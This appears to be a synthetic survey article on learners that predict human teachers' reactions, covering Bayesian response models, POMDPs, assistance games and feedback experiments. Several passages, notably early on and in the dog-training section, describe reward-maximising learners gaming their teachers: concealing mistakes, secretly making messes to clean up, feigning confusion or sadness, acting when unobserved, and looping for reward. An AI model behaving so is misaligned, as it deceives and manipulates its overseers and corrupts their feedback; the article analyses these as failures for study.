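# Machine learners that anticipate how their human teachers will respond

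## What it means for a learner to anticipate its teacher

Some machines have to find out what a person wants because nobody could specify it beforehand. They watch demonstrations, ask questions, or try things and observe the reaction. Researchers call such a machine a learner and the person its teacher, even when the person only reacts to what the machine does. A learner anticipates its teacher when it predicts how the teacher will react to a possible question or action and uses that prediction to decide what to ask or do.

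*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) surveys such systems and gives the example of a robot cleaning an apartment whose owner judges the job by how clean the place looks. The robot does not know whether sweeping dust under the rug is acceptable. If it does so while the owner is out, and she comes home pleased, it has learned almost nothing, because she would have been pleased whether or not she minds hidden dust. Cederborg suggests that the robot sweep the dust under the rug when she happens to be watching, so that it can learn from her reaction. This approach relies on a prediction that, if she sees it happen, she will react one way if she minds hidden dust and another way if she doesn't.

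Most work on learning from people does not have the learner predict how its teacher will respond. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting language models to human preferences, annotators pick the better of two outputs, and a second model learns to score outputs so that its scores agree with the picks. The person is treated as a source of labels. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the underlying assumption that each person has a hidden reward function, which her choices reveal with some noise. Learning from demonstrations or ratings usually works in a similar way, with the learner inferring a goal from the person's behaviour.

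A forward model predicts what a person will do from assumptions about her beliefs and goals, and an inverse model infers her beliefs and goals from what she did (Ho and Griffiths, 2021, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*). The rug trick needs both. The robot uses the forward model to predict how an owner who minds and an owner who doesn't would react. Because the predictions differ, it acts, then uses the inverse model to infer from the actual reaction whether its owner minds. People do this constantly, as when a driver wonders whether another car will yield if she accelerates (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*). Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to explain or predict what others do by attributing beliefs, goals and knowledge to them.

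### What the learner is after

A learner can use good predictions about its teacher for different purposes. Cederborg's survey distinguishes learners built to find out what the teacher would like them to do from learners built to get something from the teacher, such as rewards or knowledge about how the world works. The code for both can look identical. For example, the designer of a robot that maximises presses of a "good" button minus presses of a "bad" button may simply want the presses, or may want the robot to do what the teacher wants and be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the presses measure this.

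Cederborg distinguishes getting button presses from being helpful by considering what a clever learner would do. If the teacher gives more praise than blame during training and stops once the learner is done, the learner can raise its total reward by deliberately learning slowly. If she gives more blame than praise, the learner benefits from making the interaction so unpleasant that she gives up. It can also avoid blame by concealing a mistake, or create a chance of praise by secretly making a mess and then cleaning it up. This behavior would satisfy a designer who wanted button presses, but one who wanted a helpful robot would call it failure, and the fault would lie in the original interpretation of what the buttons mean.

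Real teachers do give feedback that a learner could exploit. Cederborg reports an experiment by Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil in which an agent went somewhere it should not have gone, then made a series of correct moves back to its starting point. People tended to give more positive than negative feedback over the whole loop, so a learner that adds up rewards would infer that they wanted it to keep going in circles. The feedback fitted better with the view that each piece is a noisy comment on the latest choice of action. A learner that interprets feedback this way treats a harsh teacher's responses as information, so it gains nothing by avoiding her.

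Each of these tricks depends on predicting that the teacher will stop praising when the training ends, or that she won't notice the mistake. The rug question depends on the same kind of prediction. Sometimes the outward behaviour is also the same. A learner that maximises rewards could look confused when it knows it has done well, so that the teacher praises it, and look sad after a failure, so that she holds back the blame. A learner that wants to know her wishes also has reason to look confused when it really needs feedback, but it has reason to avoid looking sad, because praise given out of sympathy gives it no information about the task.

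An agent by Peng and colleagues, also in Cederborg's survey, is an example of the honest version. It slows down when it is uncertain what to do, so it tends to get feedback where feedback is most useful. A praise-seeker would instead invite feedback where it was already sure of the right action. Agents with a constant speed needed either more time or more actions to learn the task, though teachers liked them better. The slowdown may have helped because teachers read it as hesitation or as a request, or just because it gave them longer to think.

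### One sweep in numbers

To use a forecast, a learner has to hold several hypotheses about the goal at once. Probability, taken as a degree of belief, lets it do so: a belief of 0.4 that the owner minds hidden dust means that the robot treats this as somewhat less likely than not. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a response:

P(goal | response) = P(response | goal) × P(goal) / P(response)

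The term P(response | goal) is the response model, the learner's probability for each thing the teacher might do, given the goal and the learner's own question or action. The denominator is the probability of the response averaged over all the goals. The learner can compute this average before acting, and it is the learner's anticipation of how the teacher will respond.

The standard response model is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build on it. In its simplest form:

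P(choice c | goal) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c under that goal, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues give one justification for the formula by deriving it as the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best.

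Their larger point is that the formula fits very different kinds of behaviour once the designer decides what the person was choosing between. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible demonstrations, while someone who switches a robot off chooses between that and letting it continue. Praise or blame is treated as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, had earlier used one framework to treat demonstrations, eye gaze, button presses and spoken comments all as ambiguous evidence of the teacher's wishes.

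Suppose, with invented numbers for the rug example, that the robot starts with a belief of 0.4 that the owner minds. If she minds, a dustpan is worth one unit more to her than the rug; if she doesn't, the rug is worth one unit more, because it is quicker. With β set to 2, an owner who minds and sees the sweep objects with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. An owner who doesn't mind objects with probability 0.12. Before moving, the robot can put the chance of an objection at 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12, about 0.42. If she objects, its belief that she minds rises to 0.83. If she approves, the belief falls to 0.08.

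If the teacher is out, she sees only a clean-looking floor when she returns. Suppose she prefers this floor to the dirty one she expected by one unit, whether or not she minds hidden dust. She then approves with probability 0.88 under both goals, so her approval doesn't change the learner's belief about which goal she has.

| | Sweep while she watches | Sweep while she is out |
| --- | --- | --- |
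| Chance that she approves | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Belief that she minds, after approval | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Belief that she minds, after an objection | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A robot can use the same model of its teacher for different goals. If the goal is to learn what she wants, the robot sweeps while she watches so that it can learn from her reaction, but if the goal is her approval, it waits until she has left to avoid her disapproval. A more accurate model would make the robot better at pursuing either goal.

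The right-hand column also shows how a well-meaning robot can go wrong. If its response model ignores what the owner can see, it will treat her approval when she comes home as approval of hiding dust under the rug, lower its belief to 0.08, and hide dust from then on. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to build the owner's limited view into the response model.

What the robot learns also depends heavily on β. An objection to the sweep she sees raises the robot's belief to only 0.52 when β is 0.5, but to 0.99 when β is 5. The learner can't work out β from a person's choices alone, because doubling all the rewards and halving β predicts the same behaviour. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, estimating β therefore takes a calibration reward function. According to Horter and colleagues, developers typically fix β as a constant for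 all annotators and all comparisons. Some human behaviour, moreover, is not a noisy attempt at the best option. Gershman and colleagues stress that people often act from habit, and an owner who says "lovely" every time she walks through the door tells the robot very little.

### Layers of belief

The owner's absence mattered because of what she believed about the floor. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, comes in orders. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) defines zeroth-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, and each higher order as modeling reasoning of the order below it. "There is dust under the rug" is zeroth-order, "the owner thinks the floor is clean" is first-order, and "the owner thinks the robot knows she hates hidden dust" is second-order. People can reason at the second order, but according to *Logic in the Lab*, both children and adults have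 trouble applying it in games. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) cites an experiment in which people searched for an object that someone had hidden in one of four boxes. They tended to skip the box that stood out because they thought the hider would expect them to look there.

A learner has a practical reason to form a second-order model, that is, a model of what its teacher believes about it. An owner who believes the robot understood about the rug long ago will not take the sweep as a question. She may decide that the robot is broken and switch it off, and a robot without a second-order model would then draw the wrong lesson from the strength of her reaction.

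*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) applies the orders to a card-sorting game in which a person teaches a hidden rule to an artificial learner. The zeroth-order learner keeps beliefs about the rule. The second-order learner also models what the teacher thinks the learner knows. The paper leaves out a first-order learner because it would add only the teacher's belief about the rule, which the teacher always knows. This reasoning holds for the card game but not for the apartment, where the owner can be wrong about what happened. Cederborg, who considers the whole topic badly under-explored, describes one system, by Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, that models what the teacher thinks has happened based on what she could see.

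Papers count orders of theory of mind differently, which causes some confusion. Callaghan and colleagues treat the rule as a fact about the world, so they count a learner that infers it from the teacher's behaviour as zeroth-order. Many psychologists would already count attributing a goal to someone as theory of mind.

Formal models can nest such beliefs to any depth, but deep nesting takes a lot of computation and probably adds little. de Weerd and colleagues set simulated agents against each other in rock–paper–scissors, two enlarged versions of it, and a bidding game with five tokens. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with shallower models, while a third order added little. These games are zero-sum, unlike teaching, so the result transfers only loosely. For cooperation, *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives a different reason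 to limit the depth. An agent that reasons at order k assumes its partner reasons at order k − 1, so it coordinates best with partners one level away from its own. People typically stop at the second order, according to studies cited in that paper. A learner will misjudge its teacher if it models her as a much deeper reasoner than she is.

### Meaning, usefulness and influence

A robot with a response model and the right number of layers still has three separate questions to answer about the sweep.

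A learner may predict that its owner will shout without knowing what the shout will be about, which could be the rug, the noise or the cat. Cederborg imagines a learner that models a teacher eating candy in front of the television as a slightly clumsy attempt to damage teeth, and sets about damaging them more efficiently. How a learner interprets its teacher's behaviour depends heavily on whether it thinks the teacher is trying to inform it. When chimpanzees are looking for food and a person points to one of three locations, they follow the pointing but then don't favour that location. If the person instead appears to want the food and reaches for it without success, they correctly infer where it is. Cederborg's account of these experiments is that chimpanzees can recognise a person's goal but don't assume that the person is trying to help them.

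The learner must also predict which question will draw a useful response. By the numbers above, sweeping in the owner's view is better than sweeping alone, but asking aloud might be better than either and would leave the rug clean. To find out, the learner has to compare the owner's likely answers to possible questions, most of which it will never ask.

The calculation assumed that the robot's question would not change her wishes. Cederborg notes the same assumption in an algorithm by Sadigh and colleagues that probes a human driver's style with deliberate manoeuvres, although a driver annoyed by the probing may start to drive differently.

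## Writing the problem down as a formal model

The two main ways to formalise a learner that forecasts its teacher's reactions both build on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions over time when the true state is hidden. An interactive POMDP includes the teacher, along with her beliefs about the learner, in the hidden state. An assistance game treats the learner and teacher as two players who receive the same reward, although only the teacher knows what earns it.

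### Planning with a hidden state

A POMDP has six parts, which the robot and the rug can illustrate.

| Part | Meaning | In the apartment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Possible states of the world | Whether the owner minds hidden dust, where the dust is, whether she is watching |
| A | The learner's actions | Sweep dust under the rug, fetch the dustpan, point at the rug and wait |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and the action | Sweeping moves the dust but leaves her preference alone |
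| Ω | Possible observations | She objects, approves or does nothing |
| O | Probability of each observation, given the state and the action | The response model |
| R | Utility | Whatever the designer wants the robot to maximise |

The learner can't see the state, so it holds a belief b, which is a probability for every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief:

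b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over every state s that the world may have been in and updates the old belief to account for the action's effects. The factor O then weights each resulting state by how likely the observation was in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Sweeping doesn't change whether the owner minds, so for that part of the state the formula is just Bayes' rule.

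To choose an action, the learner applies the same update to answers it hasn't received yet:

U(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) · U(b′) ]

For each action, the learner computes the belief b′ it would hold after each possible observation, then averages the values of those beliefs, weighted by how likely each observation is. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The value of b′ depends on what the learner could do and observe next, so the calculation grows into a tree of possible actions and observations.

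A learner that follows this formula will gather information when doing so is worthwhile, even though the formula doesn't mention it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which a contestant faces two doors. One hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening for a growl carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening a door is better than listening only if the contestant is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, so one growl isn't enough. Two growls from the same side raise the probability to 97%, and opening the other door then yields 6.7 on average. A contestant who plans a few steps ahead therefore listens at least twice.

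*Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) describes a learner of this kind and a test of it with 22 human teachers. Each teacher watched a simulated robot with three balls and had to convey that a certain ball belonged at one of four distances from another, which makes 24 possible tasks. Teachers could only press the space bar, to show that they approved of something the robot was doing. The hidden state contained the task and the reason for the latest press, which could be an accident. Every half second, the robot updated its belief, looked 2.5 seconds ahead, and took the action it expected would leave it least uncertain. It stopped when it was more than 98% sure of one task.

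The robot inferred the right task in every trial. In one trial, the teacher hit the space bar by mistake after three seconds, while the robot was lighting up the wrong ball. The robot picked up that ball and explored tasks that involved it. When no further presses came, it judged the first press more and more likely to be an accident, and after 36 seconds it put the ball down and looked for another. On its own, the robot was slower than the people who secretly operated it in comparison trials. Those operators often finished after a single press at the final position, but the robot always tried other distances and waited for a second press.

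### Putting the teacher's beliefs into the state

In the ball experiment, the robot modeled the teacher as having a reason for each press but no opinion about what the robot had understood. An ordinary POMDP represents other people only as a source of randomness. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the problem by adding a second contestant to the tiger game, where opening either door sends the tiger to a random side. A contestant who treats the other as random noise can only give old growls less weight, because the other may have opened a door since. By modeling what the other has heard and wants, a contestant can predict when a door is about to open.

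Their 2005 interactive POMDP allows this by making the hidden state a pair, S × M, of a physical state and a model of the other agent. The model can be as crude as a device that acts at random, or it can include the other agent's beliefs and preferences and the assumption that she acts rationally on them. This adds steps to the belief update. For each teacher it considers possible, the learner predicts what she will do given her beliefs and preferences, how her action and its own will change the world, and what she will see as a result. It then revises the beliefs it attributes to her as she would revise them herself. Finally, it compares these predictions with what it has observed.

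Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can't observe or directly alter another agent's beliefs and preferences, which rules out what they call "mind control". The learner can change what the teacher believes only by doing something she can observe. Her preferences stay fixed, so the model can't represent an owner who starts to care about hidden dust because the robot keeps pointing at it.

The teacher may have beliefs about what the learner believes, including what it believes about her, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the model computable by building it from the bottom up, in levels that match the orders of theory of mind. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world, and the designer picks the highest level.

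*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) proposes treating learning from a person in this way. The hidden state includes the unknown details of the task, such as the angle at which a screwdriver should meet a screw, as well as the teacher's beliefs about the task and the learner. Every signal from the teacher is an observation, whether a word, gesture, glance or reward, so presses of a "good" button are evidence about what she wants.

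Woodward and Wood expect such a learner to interrupt its teacher when that would help, without anyone programming it to. Suppose it is learning to set a table, and its utility is higher the sooner it is certain how to do so. It knows where the fork goes but not where the spoon goes, and it believes the teacher thinks it is still confused about the fork. It predicts she will keep explaining the fork, which would teach it nothing. It also predicts that if it interrupts to say the fork is clear, she will revise her belief and move on to the spoon. Interrupting therefore has the higher expected utility, provided the learner plans far enough ahead to include the explanation of the spoon.

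The same reasoning leads the learner to correct misunderstandings. If it asks about the spoon and infers from the reply that the teacher thought it meant the fork, it tells her, because her next answer would otherwise be useless. Another predicted behavior is clarification, in which the learner checks whether a signal it took to mean one thing was meant as another. Clarification probably doesn't require nested beliefs, since the robot in the ball experiment had none and still sought a second press to rule out an accident. The calculation should also determine how long a robot points at something. If it points too briefly, it can't be sure the teacher noticed, and if it points too long, it delays everything that follows.

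Woodward and Wood argue for these predictions but do not test them. In the companion paper on the ball experiment, they leave the interactive version to future work. They cite earlier work by Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee in which nested models produced similar exchanges in simple cooperative settings.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a level-2 interactive POMDP to describe two players who must settle on a recipe in the cooking game Overcooked without talking. The researchers consider an exact solution intractable, so they approximate it by training in stages. They first trained partners to adapt to programs with fixed behavior, then trained the learner against those adaptive partners. When each partner could make only some of the recipes, the learner began to pick up one ingredient and hold it, as if to ask whether it suited the partner. Partners fetched the matching ingredient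 after a median of 12 steps if the ingredient suited them and 29 if it didn't. When it didn't, the learner switched in 61% of episodes to something the partner could make. Of those episodes, 21% succeeded, and none of the episodes without such a switch did.

In a study with 25 people, the same method completed 79.6% of dishes, compared with 52.0% for the next best method. This suggests that training with partners who adapt can teach a learner to probe how a partner reacts and use that reaction. It doesn't show that the learner would interrupt or correct a teacher. Any recipe earned both players the reward, so the partner had no private goal to convey. Biswas and colleagues leave such goals to future work.

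### One reward for two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the private goal. The game they define under that name, now usually called an assistance game, is a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition probabilities and discount factor, as in a POMDP, and A_H and A_R are the actions available to the human and the robot. Θ is the set of goals the human might have, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward if her goal is θ. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, they observe the state, act, see each other's action and earn the same reward. The robot should help the human get what she wants without adopting her tastes, so if it sees that she wants coffee, it should bring her some rather than want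 coffee itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts such a helper with autocomplete, which predicts the user's next action when it should complement that action.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach even if nobody tells her to. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution she therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

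Finding the best pair of policies for two players who know different things is generally much harder than solving a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator that instructs both players before the human learns her goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a meal that could be a sandwich or tomato soup. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The coordinator doesn't know which meal she wants, but it can learn about her goal from her action because it chose the rule she is following. The problem is therefore a POMDP, in which a single agent acts, observes and updates its belief about a hidden state. Here the hidden state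 is the state of the world together with the human's goal.

The robot sees everything that the coordinator sees, so both hold the same belief about the human's goal. The human can work out this belief too, because she knows P₀, the rule and every action so far. She therefore never has to guess what the robot thinks, and the nesting of beliefs disappears. This depends on the human and the robot agreeing on the rule. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, the robot's new belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action it saw. For example, the robot can infer from tomatoes that she wants soup only because she would have prepared bread if she wanted a sandwich.

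Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players with an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". Without an agreement, players may do badly. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, programs that had learned the cooking game together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with new partners. Some pairs failed even when both had learned to make the same recipe, probably because each relied on signals that the other didn't know.

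### Certainty or the teacher's reward

The two frameworks also differ in what the learner maximises.

| | Interactive POMDP, as Woodward and Wood propose it | Assistance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who shares the goal | The learner has its own utility, and its model of the teacher has another | Both players share one reward function, which only the teacher knows |
| Where the nesting stops | At a level the designer picks | At the learner's belief, which the teacher can compute |
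| Utility | Certainty about the task, in their examples | The teacher's own reward |
| What has to be in place beforehand | A model of how someone acts at the lowest level | A policy that both players follow |

Woodward and Wood measure certainty by negative entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 bits when the learner is sure to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. The rug example shows how this utility can go wrong. Suppose the owner is about to go away, and the robot can point at the rug first. Each sweep is worth one unit if it is done the way she prefers and nothing otherwise. She reacts to the pointing as she would to the sweep itself, with the same probabilities as before, but the interruption is worth minus half a unit to her.

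Pointing reduces the robot's expected entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.51, so a robot that maximises certainty will always point. A robot that maximises her reward considers what it would do with the answer. Without an answer, it sweeps dust under the rug and has a 60% chance of being right, which an answer raises to 88%. The answer is worth 0.28 units per sweep, so the robot should leave her alone if it will sweep only once while she is away, but ask if it will sweep ten times, since the answer is then worth 2.8 units.

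Entropy also doesn't measure whether the learner is right. A robot that misreads her approval and becomes sure that she likes hidden dust gets the same score as one that has correctly learned that she hates it. Woodward and Wood think a broader measure is needed once a robot also has to carry out tasks, and suggest the cost to the human as she would judge it. They expect the robot to keep communicating, because it might learn that she finds a chore painful and take it over.

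Maximising the teacher's reward can also go wrong if the designer measures that reward badly. Woodward and Wood list how to measure whether the human is pleased among their open questions. If the measure is her approval, the robot again does best by waiting until she is out. An assistance game avoids this in theory, because its reward depends on her actual goal, whether or not she approves. But the learner then has to infer that goal, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the learner is uncertain about which utility function a person has but never about whether she has one. An owner may never have thought about hidden dust and may make up her mind only when she sees it. The robot would treat her first reaction as evidence of a preference she already had.

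A learner that maximises her reward also has no reason to learn anything that won't affect its own future choices. This is sensible if its model covers everything it will ever do. But a robot that expects to sweep only once won't ask about the rug, so it will know no more about her wishes if she later asks it to clean the whole apartment.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because the tree of possible actions and answers branches at every step. If the robot in the ball experiment had six actions to choose from, with a press or no press after each, every step would multiply the number of branches by 12. Looking 2.5 seconds ahead takes five steps and would give about 250,000 branches. Looking ten seconds ahead takes 20 steps and would give about 4 × 10²¹. A learner may well need to look that far ahead to foresee the effect of an interruption.

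Nesting multiplies the work again, because to predict the teacher, the learner also has to solve her planning problem, which may contain a model of the learner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that with at most M models at each level, solving a problem with l levels requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. If M is ten, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4. Each POMDP is itself hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every case with an unlimited horizon.

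Researchers have reduced some of these computational demands more than others. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of nested beliefs instead of all of them. This reduces the computation needed to update beliefs, but not the number of possible plans. Other learners track nested beliefs without planning over them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids nesting by representing everyone's beliefs together as a single point in a geometric space, but it covers only first-order beliefs.

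Assistance games have no nesting, but they have a similar problem because the number of rules available to the coordinator grows quickly. In the cooking example, each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 4² rules for the human and four actions for the robot, or 64 combinations at each step. With ten recipes, it has more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoided listing the rules by computing the human's best response to each plan the robot might follow.

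*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the game repeats and the human's preference can change from round to round. It compares learners with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's reward in the long run unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most experts believe is false. Its algorithms reach this limit, and the human and the assistant can learn separately. However, the human still has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which an ordinary teacher wouldn't do.

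### A general definition of machine theory of mind

Both frameworks start from a set of possible teachers that somebody has already written down. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines the problem of producing such models in the first place. The definition has two parts:

f: agents × environments → models

m: environments → insights

A model m takes a description of a situation and returns what Cuzzolin calls insights about the agent in it, such as her intention, her mood or her likely next action. The process f produces the model and revises it as evidence comes in. In a second version, f takes a class of agents, so a robot could start with a model of apartment owners in general and develop one for its own owner as it learns about her. A response model fits this definition if the situation includes the learner's own question and the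 insight is the predicted reaction.

Cuzzolin adds eight principles drawn from psychology, neuroscience and AI. One is that the machine should actively look for evidence to resolve ambiguities, as a person might ask a friend who is tapping on the table whether he is bored or worried. Cuzzolin thinks researchers have made little use of this so far. Another principle is that the machine should have higher-order theory of mind, and Cuzzolin names interactive POMDPs as one way to achieve it.

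The proposal lists reducing uncertainty, earning reward, predicting accurately and testing hypotheses as separate objectives, and the designer may choose any function to combine them into a utility. It gives no procedure for computing f or for choosing what to ask. The definition alone excludes very little, since even a table of someone's past reactions would count as a model.

Designers often build the model of the teacher by hand. In the ball experiment, Woodward and Wood assumed that after the right ball lit up, the chance that the teacher would press the space bar rose over two seconds to a peak of 0.1. They chose the shape of that curve by intuition.

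## Modelling how real teachers respond

Woodward and Wood guessed how a teacher behaves, but a designer can instead draw on experiments in which people taught machines. In most of these experiments, the teachers gave rewards and punishments. In the simplest model of such a teacher, she rewards good actions and punishes bad ones, with occasional mistakes, but people also use rewards in other ways.

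In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had people train a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal. The trainers used rewards to guide the robot as well as to judge it, and they changed their behaviour as they formed a view of how it learned. For instance, a trainer might reward a robot standing next to a bowl because she wants it to pick the bowl up. A learner that treats every reward as feedback on past actions will learn that standing there was right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures.

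People also used the reward signal to encourage the robot, and they gave more positive than negative feedback. When praise is this common, it is weaker evidence than an objection. Suppose a teacher praises 90% of right actions and 50% of wrong ones, and objects to the rest. If the learner initially thinks an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, praise raises its estimate of the probability that the action was right to only 0.64, while an objection lowers it to 0.17. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave teachers a separate button for encouragement. The teachers then used the reward button less to encourage the robot, which made their rewards easier to interpret.

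### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extends the loop experiment described earlier to test whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. Someone who thought of the learner as collecting rewards would make sure that no detour earned more reward than the task, while someone who thought of rewards as messages would mark each action right or wrong without worrying about the total.

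Online participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying out of the garden in the four bottom-right tiles. Feedback ranged from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1). In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog.

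One loop leads up the path, right, down through the garden and back to the start. Participants' feedback for its six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so they rewarded the dog more for fixing its mistake than they punished it for making it. They also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would want to keep walking.

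The size of the problem depends on the teacher. Feedback from 15 of the 39 people closely matched a strategy of rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. For a simple calculation, suppose that both kinds of teacher give 0.5 for each step they like, −0.5 for each step they dislike and 1 for entering the house.

| Route | Steps | Total if she rewards only correct steps | Total if she rewards any step onto the path |
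| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight home | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Once around the loop, then home | 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Back and forth on the path for six steps, then home | 10 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

A learner that sums rewards will therefore put off going home. If the walk can go on indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, going straight home is worth about 2.5, while circling forever is worth about 17 with the first teacher and pacing forever is worth 50 with the second. The dog never enters the house, although both teachers gave their largest reward for entering it.

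A learner that treats feedback as messages applies Bayes' rule to the behaviours the teacher might be trying to teach:

P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × Π P(feedback | state, action, target)

The product includes every step so far, and each reward is evidence about one action in one place. With the first teacher, the learner infers from the scolding that turning into the garden was wrong, so it has no reason to walk the loop again. The second teacher is harder to interpret. She praises the dog both for walking towards the house and for walking away from it, and if the learner treats all praise as meaning "that was the correct step", the two kinds of praise cancel out. Cederborg notes that neither model in the earlier version of the experiment fully captured how people used the feedback.

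Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their feedback once a dog starts exploiting it. They ran three more experiments, each with 180 people, using learners that responded to the feedback they received. Some learners maximised rewards and others treated rewards as messages. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. People did not reduce their rewards more for dogs that exploited them than for other dogs. In one experiment, the learners that planned ahead, which are best at exploiting loops, received slightly larger rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy with muddy feet.

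Simulated teachers succeeded with every learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing the learner for stepping on garden tiles or moving backward. The human teachers didn't adopt this strategy.

These learners were virtual, their world was tiny, and the teachers lost nothing by giving feedback. The total feedback for a loop may also shrink with time. When 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days, their total for the six-step loop fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. But they still gave about 0.43 for each correct step, nearly as much as praise. People also seem to use punishment to communicate. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports four experiments. In one, people expected harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones.

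### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

A teacher can praise an action early in training and criticise the same action later, because she has come to expect more. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, told online participants that a virtual dog was bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing green tiles. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green tiles but wasn't the shortest.

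| How the dog had behaved before | Average feedback on the first step of the third round (−50 to 50) |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The paper doesn't state how many people took part. The difference between the bad dog and each of the other two was statistically significant, but those two did not differ reliably from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage function as a model of such feedback:

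A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about +5 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best. Meanwhile, the best action's advantage falls towards zero. This would explain why teachers give less feedback as training goes on, although they may also just get tired.

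Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the teacher's feedback f directly as an estimate of the advantage. The learner has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action and depends on adjustable parameters θ. After each action, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

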